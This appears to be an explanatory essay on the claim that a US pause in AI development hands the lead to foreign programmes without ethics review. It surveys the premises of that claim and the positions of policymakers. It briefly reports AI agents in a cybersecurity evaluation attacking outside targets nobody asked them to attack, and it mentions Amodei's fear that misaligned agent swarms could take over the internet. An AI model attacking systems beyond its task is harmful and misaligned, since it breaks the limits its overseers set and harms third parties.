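# The argument that pausing AI hands the lead to foreign programmes without ethics review

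## Ethics review, pauses and the race argument

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that if the United States stops, foreign programmes without ethics review, usually meaning China's, will carry on and take the lead. By 2026, many of the people who want to slow down frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, work for the companies that build it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an immediate slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson then said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its competitive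 edge to China. Qi (2026) relayed the remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Ethics review is a term from medical research, and what it covers there is narrower than the argument needs.

### What an ethics committee does

In an ethics review, a committee examines a research project and can approve, change or refuse it on ethical grounds. Americans call the committee an institutional review board; elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee or board.

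A hospital team might want to know whether a common blood-pressure pill works better at bedtime than at breakfast, and plan to assign 300 patients to one or the other at random. Before enrolling anyone, the team sends the ethics committee an application. It includes the study plan and consent form, and explains how the team will find patients, how it will keep records private, and what the doctors will do if someone's blood pressure drops too far overnight.

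*Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* describes ethics committees as a mix of clinicians, scientists and members of the community. A committee can withhold approval until the research team has dealt with its concerns. In the United States, federally supported research falls under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which requires the committee to find that the team has kept risks to a minimum, for instance by relying on procedures the patients would undergo anyway. The committee must also find the remaining risks reasonable, given the likely benefit to the patients and the importance of what the study may teach.

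Suppose the committee's members worry that older patients will get up in the night, feel dizzy and fall. They send the application back and ask the team to exclude people with a history of falls, phone every patient in the first week and rewrite the consent form in plainer language. The team makes the changes and the committee approves the study. If the team had refused, the study could not have started. After approval, the team still has to report serious unexpected harm and ask the committee before changing the plan, and the committee can suspend or terminate its approval mid-study.

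The review exists to protect the 300 patients. *EthicAlly* (2025) traces the legal requirement for it, which most jurisdictions now impose on biomedical studies, to grave human rights violations in past experiments. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a committee "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It should therefore not consider whether the bedtime study might later lead insurers to change what they pay for.

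Safety oversight, by contrast, means testing, auditing and limits meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. It concerns what a finished system might do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers, or act in ways its operators can no longer correct. It also uses different tools from ethics review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, that government agencies or licensed outsiders test it, and that independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access.

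An incident from July 2026 shows how little ethics review of the medical kind has to do with AI safety. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even the most conscientious medical ethics committee would have made no difference, because the evaluation had no patients or volunteers to protect. Much AI research never reaches such a committee. For the machine-learning paper *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), the researchers answered "NA" to a conference's standard question about ethics approval because their work involved no human subjects.

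Some ethics review comes closer to the question people ask about frontier AI. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) describes a newer procedure, the Ethics and Society Review, which makes a project's funding depend on whether the researchers have engaged with its effects on society. But having an ethics committee does not determine how thoroughly a laboratory tests its models, so the lack of an ethics board abroad does not by itself show that the AI built there is more dangerous.

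### Pausing, pacing, and who else has to do it

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier models, for a set time or until some condition is met. The present debate began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

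The letter's request was narrower than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The limit might apply only to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. The institute also argued that six months is too short for foreign rivals to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. But it conceded that putting proper governance in place would take longer than six months. This weakens its reassurance about rivals, which covers only the first six months, because there will be pressure to extend the pause if the governance work is unfinished.

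In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a further statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Because this prohibition has no end date, nobody can promise that a rival won't catch up before it is lifted.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two would now be worth a great deal, but he asks for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. In his version, companies keep training models but take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. One form of pacing is a waiting period before a company may use a new model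 to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has suggested that the law start at 60 to 90 days. Johnson's remark about a moratorium therefore did not address Amodei's proposal.

Restraint is unilateral when a country or company pauses or slows its AI development whatever its rivals do, and joint when rivals accept a limit together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This unilateral pause was short. Anthropic also paused, and both companies largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A month before the incident, Anthropic had argued that a single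 company can stop easily enough, but that the main effect is to hand leadership to whoever keeps going, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

The 2023 letter called for joint restraint, through a pause that was to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors". It matters who counts as a key actor. Amodei's plan has companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and has their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. An agreement confined to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be joint among those three, but from Beijing's perspective it would be unilateral American restraint, and every objection about China would apply to it.

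### The argument in five premises

The race argument, in general, is that a country should not restrain its AI development because a rival will not restrain its own. The version that mentions ethics review has five premises:

1. Foreign programmes skip ethics review.
2. Skipping it makes them faster.
3. They are close enough to overtake the United States.
4. Their winning would be worse than the risks of going fast.
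5. No joint limit is available.

So restraint at home is a mistake.

Whether a follower is "close enough" in premise (3) depends on whether the leader's lead is shorter than the delay in question. The lead is the time the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. A lead of a few months would outlast a two-week wait but might not outlast a year's halt. Using this premise against pacing therefore requires a much smaller lead, or a much longer series of delays, than using it against an open-ended pause.

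Premise (4) compares two dangers, and people who agree about everything else can disagree about it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regards China getting ahead as the biggest risk America faces on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei similarly rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he supports slowing down because he thinks coordinated pacing can allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead.

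Premise (5) is a forecast about diplomacy. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) defends it by drawing on experience with an earlier attempt to set up a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks. By its account, the obstacle was getting rival states to commit to such a body, not working out what the body should do.

### Dropping the premise about ethics review

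Premise (1) may well be false, at least as a statement about the law. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a Chinese regulation translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires organisations doing ethically risky research to set up review committees, and its list of risky topics includes some kinds of AI. The regulation has not made Chinese experts keen to slow down. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that on 2 December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI but does not set policy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not accept restrictions that hinder it. Requiring ethics review is consistent with opposing a slowdown, because an ethics committee judges projects one at a time and has no power to decide that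 a country should stop training larger models. China could send every AI project through review and still build the next model as fast as its chips allow.

So a person can replace premises (1) and (2) with "the rival will not pause" and reach the same conclusion. Many people who make the argument do this. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Neither sentence mentions ethics boards. Prasad and Welch don't rely on them either in *AI Race*, a reply to the 2023 letter. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finishing line and in which each side's position mattered at every moment. If China drew level even briefly, they argue, its leaders might see a chance to attack Taiwan that would soon pass. This is an argument for premises (3) and (4) only. Prasad and Welch would keep racing "unless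 existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming".

Premise (1) mostly supports the other premises. It gives a reason why a rival might be quick, and it suggests that people who cut corners with research subjects will also cut corners with dangerous machines. This is a plausible guess about character but weak evidence, because it moves from ethics review to safety oversight without looking at how the rival tests its models. Proving premise (1) would not be enough to establish the conclusion, since a programme may have no ethics committee and still be years behind.

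### One-sided and joint limits

The first four premises all give some support to the case against a unilateral pause but very little to the case against a joint one, because if Chinese laboratories stop as well, it hardly matters how fast they would have been or how near they had come. Only premise (5) bears directly on a joint pause. It combines two claims, that China would not agree and that nobody could check whether China was keeping its word. The second claim is about verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check on one another. If verification fails, the other premises become relevant again, because the size of the lead then determines how much a party could gain by cheating.

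Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter repeatedly proposes a treaty with China while an opponent objects that America cannot stop alone. Its author argues that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and supports this with quotations. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, says the aim is not to have one country stop and fall behind.

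In November, Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he said that the United States should not pause unless a global pause included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He therefore accepts most of premise (5) as a prediction but does not treat it as settled. Bessent's position may also be less firm than it sounds. The Center for American Progress points out that he was assuming China would not cooperate on governing AI, so a Chinese offer to cooperate might change his answer, or might show that it had never depended on China.

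The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is one of the few exceptions. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Premise (3) does apply here, because the opening pause gives up some of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree to a slowdown. How much of the lead the United States can safely give up this way depends on how long the talks last and how large the lead is when they begin.

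## The case that restraint hands the lead to less scrupulous states

The plainest statements of the ethics version of this argument come from people in and around the American military. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the AI contest with China was "already over". According to Faulconbridge's report for Reuters, Chaillan said that Chinese companies had to work with their government and were investing heavily in AI while ignoring ethics. American companies such as Google, he said, were reluctant to work with the state on AI, and Americans were holding long debates about its ethics. He said the United States would have no chance of competing in 15 to 20 years.

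Chaillan objected to ethical debate, not to review by a committee. He also blamed slow innovation, and he had resigned because the military kept putting officials without relevant experience in charge of cyber projects. Even if he was right about all of this, his account doesn't show how much delay the ethical debate caused.

In July 2023 Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, then in charge of the Air Force's plans and programs, told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Americans have "a moral compass" but others will "go for the ends regardless of what means have to be employed". He attributed this to the country's "Judeo-Christian" foundation. Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries’ because of ‘Judeo-Christian society’* (2023) noted that Russia's leaders were then justifying their invasion of Ukraine as a defence of Christian society, so religious heritage looks like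 a poor guide to who will respect the laws of war. Moore named no country, and his claim was about how adversaries fight. A state that fights brutally can still review its research carefully.

Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense who has advised two military AI companies, made the point more cautiously in *AI Is Already at War* (2023). She wrote that China might not observe the ethical limits that America and its allies accept, especially on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without waiting for a person's approval. This version at least explains where the speed would come from. If American drones need a person's approval to fire and Chinese drones don't, the Chinese drones may fire first. But that would save time in battle, not help Chinese engineers train their next model sooner.

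### The general who thought ethics rules helped

Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, answered the complaint about American ethics in March 2021, seven months before Chaillan made it. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race* described them as more restrictive than any list China's military had made public. Groen denied that the principles slowed anything down. He argued that commanders will not use a system they do not trust, and that they come to trust it through testing in the conditions where it will have to work.

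Much of what the Pentagon calls ethics is close to quality control. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, explained that companies tend to build algorithms for problems with plenty of balanced examples, such as telling cats from dogs. The military may need to find a type of missile launcher when the enemy has only one or two. An algorithm trained on unsuitable data will miss it, and an army that skipped the checks will find this out in combat.

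Groen was as worried about China as Chaillan was. He pointed out that Beijing aimed to dominate AI by 2030, and that the Pentagon was already writing budgets that ran to 2027. But he blamed American slowness on problems such as unconnected networks, which meant units had to fly hard drives to remote bases.

As head of the office, Groen had an interest in defending its guidelines. His argument also supports tests better than prohibitions. Requiring a team to test its target-recognition software should improve it, but forbidding the software to fire on its own removes an option that the enemy may keep, however much commanders trust the software. Groen therefore has a good reply to Chaillan, but not to Flournoy's worry about autonomous weapons.

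### What a rival could do with a lead

The wider case against restraint starts from what a rival could do with better AI, even if it held the advantage only briefly. It does not depend on the rival's research being unethical.

Flournoy argues that if China led in military AI, it could operate at a pace the United States could not match and do more damage to American networks and infrastructure through cyberattacks. Her main example is a war over Taiwan, in which China would fight close to home with massed forces while the United States sent far fewer units a long way. She proposes making up some of the difference with large numbers of cheap unmanned aircraft and vessels. That plan depends on American AI being good enough to run them, so a Chinese lead would make it harder for the United States to compensate for having fewer forces there.

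Prasad and Welch add that economic growth could lead to the same danger. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI lifts growth in one to 10 per cent a year while the other stays at 3 per cent. After ten years the faster economy is almost twice as large. Output matters in a long war. Germany and Japan had the better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies then overwhelmed them with equipment, some of it from a car industry that was able to switch to making tanks.

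The fear that China would use even a brief advantage to attack Taiwan draws on what Nick Mulder, a Cornell historian cited by Prasad and Welch, calls "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to get worse. Japan's leaders felt this pressure in late 1941, when they attacked the United States partly because they thought waiting would leave them more dependent on it. A pause with a published end date might put China's leaders in a similar position, ahead for the moment but expecting to be overtaken. American laboratories could make up the lost ground afterwards, but that would not reverse a Chinese takeover of Taiwan.

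This is the best reason for thinking that a few months might matter, but it is also a reason to worry about an American lead. Mulder was describing leaders who see their country declining. If the United States pulled steadily ahead, China's leaders would feel that time was running out, and they might attack Taiwan as a result. Whether an American lead deters or provokes an attack depends on how Beijing expects the gap to change.

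The case also rests on the kind of government that would hold the lead. A state that wants to watch its whole population needs people to read messages and review camera footage, and it can employ only so many. Flournoy writes that American intelligence analysts once had to watch thousands of hours of video to find objects that a model now finds in seconds or minutes. A secret police force could search for faces in the same way. A government with obedient machines would also not have to worry that some police officers refuse orders to shoot at a crowd. Abroad, it could threaten another country's power grid or cut off AI services that foreign businesses depend on.

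Vice President JD Vance warned that an American pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the remark in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to criticise the thinking behind it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that losing the race would be "devastating for global values", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, also fears that authoritarian states will win the race.

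This argument would hold even if every Chinese laboratory had an exemplary ethics committee, because the harm comes from AI that does exactly what the government wants. It is less persuasive to people who mainly fear loss of control, because a system that nobody can correct or stop would be no more useful to Beijing than to Washington.

### Research that moves abroad

A pause in one country might move dangerous research abroad instead of stopping it. Suppose the United States forbids training runs above a certain size. A company that wants to carry on could rent computing power in a country outside the pause and run the training remotely, so its researchers might not have to leave home. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to do this, so the work that escaped the pause would tend to be the most careless.

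Governments outside the pause could offer money and data centres to anyone willing to move there, since they might never get a better chance to overtake the leaders. As they caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause, whether or not the safety work it was meant to allow was finished.

Opponents of a pause have made this argument since 2023. They usually add that getting every country to join would be very hard, because each could gain by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing AI development in secret.

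Unlike the military argument, this one assumes that safety oversight is looser abroad, since a careless researcher would gain little by moving to a country with equally strict limits. It assumes nothing about ethics review, and it applies to any country with enough chips and no such limits, not just China.

How much research would move abroad depends on how easily developers can get computing power there. A small team can rent a few hundred foreign chips without attracting attention. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide. A government could also forbid its companies to train or pay for such models overseas. The argument is therefore stronger against a long pause, which would leave time to build the data centres, than against a six-month pause.

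### The argument in American politics

American politicians have used the race argument against measures much milder than a pause. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters called this provision a moratorium, although it would have paused regulation rather than AI development. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that any Republican who voted to remove the provision would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, also appealed to a race with China, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

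Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted states to stay free to protect their citizens, including workers in Tennessee's creative industries. Protecting songwriters in Nashville seems unlikely to let China overtake the United States. The better argument for the provision was that a company that has to follow fifty sets of rules spends money on lawyers that it could have spent on engineers. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision (Hendrix, 2025).

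Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, regretted the vote. In a statement to StateScoop, he contrasted the American "patchwork" of state rules with the "coordinated national strategies" of countries like China. His complaint was nearly the opposite of Chaillan's, because he worried that China was well organised and did not say it was unscrupulous.

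The White House published its AI Action Plan later that month under the title "Winning the Race". In the passages that Arbel and Tokson quote, the reason for hurrying is that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and take the economic and military benefits. Those passages contain no claim about Chinese ethics or safety. The plan called for less red tape. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks, which has no obvious bearing on a race with another country.

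Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since stated premise (4) outright. Writing about military AI, he accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI act as people intend. Democrats use the argument too. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will "fall behind everywhere".

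Sometimes the argument becomes an accusation of disloyalty. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who was promoting a moratorium on new data centres, invited two Chinese experts to an event on AI. Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) questioned "whose side he's really on". The guests were Xue Lan, who chairs a Chinese national committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Their job titles count against the idea that nobody in China works on AI safety or governance, though they do not show how much influence either man has over Chinese laboratories.

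#### Trump's answer to a slowdown

Amodei's essay in September 2026 gave opponents an actual slowdown to argue against. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help deal with the technology's risks. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

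Chaillan had reached the same conclusion in 2021 from the opposite belief, that China had already won. People who disagree about who is ahead can thus agree that America must not slow down, so their reasoning may depend less on the size of the lead than it appears to.

Trump also called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference where Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was speaking. If Trump is right, China hardly matters, because a slowdown would do some harm and make no one safer even if no other country had an AI laboratory. Only someone who thinks the danger is real and wants to carry on anyway needs the race argument.

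David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, gave an answer that fits badly with Trump's. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes him telling the companies that if their unreleased models are frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible". He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals, a charge others make against the race argument. But if slowing down hands the lead to China, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or the companies choose it. Sacks's position makes sense only if he thinks the companies won't stop, or if China is not his main objection.

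*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that there are two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models, free to download and modify, on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan requires tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it, so the plan would make it hard for American companies to compete for those users. This disadvantage would begin at once, whether or not China catches up at the frontier.

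#### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

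Castro's think tank, ITIF, replied the same day. "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," Castro said in the statement (ITIF, 2026), and he argued that a decisive Chinese lead would leave the underlying risks in place. This is the simplest form of the race argument, and it is hard to answer if only the United States pauses.

Some of the bill's critics did not oppose a pause itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he called a permanent and unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He would rather let companies build stronger systems once they can show an independent authority that those systems are under control. Others made an objection to the drafting that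 does not depend on competition with China. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that the bill bans any system able to automate AI research, which its own sponsors say current models can do.

Sanders has two replies to the point about China. In *Pause AI Development NOW* he wrote that a superintelligence that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem", not just an American or Chinese one. He also told Cappelletti that the two countries would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them. It would end when the new department had its rules ready, whatever China was doing by then. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry,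 object to this.

In their reported remarks, none of the politicians claimed that China lacks ethics review, or even that it lacks safety rules.

| Date | Speaker | Arguing against | Claim about the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Chaillan | Slow innovation and long ethical debates | Its companies invest without regard to ethics |
| July 2023 | Moore | No particular measure | Some adversaries recognise no moral limits; no country named |
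| October 2023 | Flournoy | A pause | It may accept fewer ethical limits on autonomous weapons |
| June 2025 | Cruz and Kelly | State AI laws | Only that it is racing |
| July 2025 | Castro | State AI laws | Only that it is racing, with a national strategy |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson | Red tape | Only that there is a race to win |
| September 2026 | Trump | A slowdown | Only that it is behind and must stay there |
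| September 2026 | Leavy | Amodei's plan | It already leads in open-weight models |
| September 2026 | Castro, for ITIF | The Sanders-Casar bill | Only that it will not stop |
| September 2026 | Marcus | The Sanders-Casar bill | None; the United States would fall behind |

Whether China will stop depends partly on what the United States offers it. On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he did not want to cooperate with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Any argument that no joint limit is available therefore has to account for the American refusal as well as the Chinese one.

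## The case for slowing down on terms that include China

Some of the people who want American companies to slow down worry about China as much as their opponents do. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026) quotes the remark with dismay in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei's plan would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Others would pause first and negotiate afterwards, or halt only under a treaty that also binds China. None of them thinks China's conduct means the United States should go as fast as it can.

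### Amodei's three steps

Two things persuaded Amodei that AI was moving too fast. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. AI had been doing more and more of this work since about the summer of 2026, and he feared that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei argued that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

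Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else. The later steps depend on it, because a company that slows down will want to know that its competitors have done the same.

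Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this would be legally difficult without government help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the others are complying.

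Only the third step needs Beijing's cooperation, so Amodei had to say how far American companies could slow down without it. He said the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, he argued, projects linked to the party would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, or, if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

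This means the size of the lead limits how long American companies can slow down. If the lead is nine months, they can together spend up to nine months on safety work before China moves ahead. Supporters of the race argument want to keep all nine months. Amodei thinks a lead is worth having partly because it gives companies time to be cautious.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control and then assumes that China's AI would obey its government. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. Bauschard also asks what the United States is supposed to be leading in, which is a harder objection to answer. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories and hospitals. Any estimate of how many months the United States could slow down without losing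 its lead is therefore only as reliable as the measure of that lead.

### Export controls

Anything that holds China back adds to the budget. Amodei therefore insists on export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or access to them abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the September essay asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. The second essay backs three chip bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

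Amodei also wants to stop companies in authoritarian countries from training models on the outputs of stronger ones without permission, a practice known as unauthorised distillation. He wants American laboratories to improve their security too. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could wipe out a nine-month lead in an afternoon.

Anthropic makes the same case in a paper on what the contest might look like in 2028. The company describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies have a large advantage in it because of their own innovation and export controls. It argues that the main task is to avoid wasting that advantage.

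China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms and technology policy, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims are hard to combine. Washington could offer to relax its export controls in return for a Chinese limit on AI, but Amodei wants to negotiate "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out that offer. China would need some other reason to agree, such as an American slowdown or its own fear of an accident. Smaller agreements, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, may not need such a bargain. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards setting one up with China.

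### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In November Amodei gave three reasons for opposing a pause: the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, AI's great benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He feels the loss from delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Only the first of these reasons depends on China. If China joined a pause, patients would still wait longer for new treatments, and companies that could have built AI safely would still be prevented from doing so. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not make this promise conditional on China stopping too, so he would accept unilateral restraint in at least one case.

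On 6 December, Amodei was more open to a joint pause, provided the participating countries could verify it, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such a halt would last.

He thought a slowdown without a formal pause was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and restrict China's access to chips and distillation. China would hold back because advanced AI threatens the Communist Party, AsiaOne reported. EconoTimes reported that, in an optimistic scenario, this would give researchers another year or two to work on safety.

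China could slow down without signing an agreement, which is the main attraction of this approach. But its leaders would do so only if they feared powerful AI more than falling behind, and tighter chip controls would give them more reason to fear falling behind.

### Anthropic's delay and its interests

In his second essay, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

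Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", explaining that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's other research was continuing, however, and Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project's model put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two or three days, probably a slight underestimate.

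When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. An outsider can't easily tell, but an evaluator working inside the company might be able to, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step.

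Anthropic is a competitor in the race that Amodei wants to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning at the time of the first essay. It had just reported two profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, however sincere Amodei may be. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.

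The restrictions on China would also help Anthropic commercially. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models, and Shultz regards distillation as a commercial worry that Amodei has presented as a threat to national security. Distillation can be both, because a Chinese company that distils Anthropic's models takes some of its customers and shortens the American lead.

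Other parts of the plan would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants the company to remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it has complied with every safety law, and he wants states to be free to regulate more strictly than Congress in most areas. A company interested only in protecting its position would probably have asked for one mild federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

He defends staying in the race by arguing for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit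 doesn't justify the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low for superintelligence.

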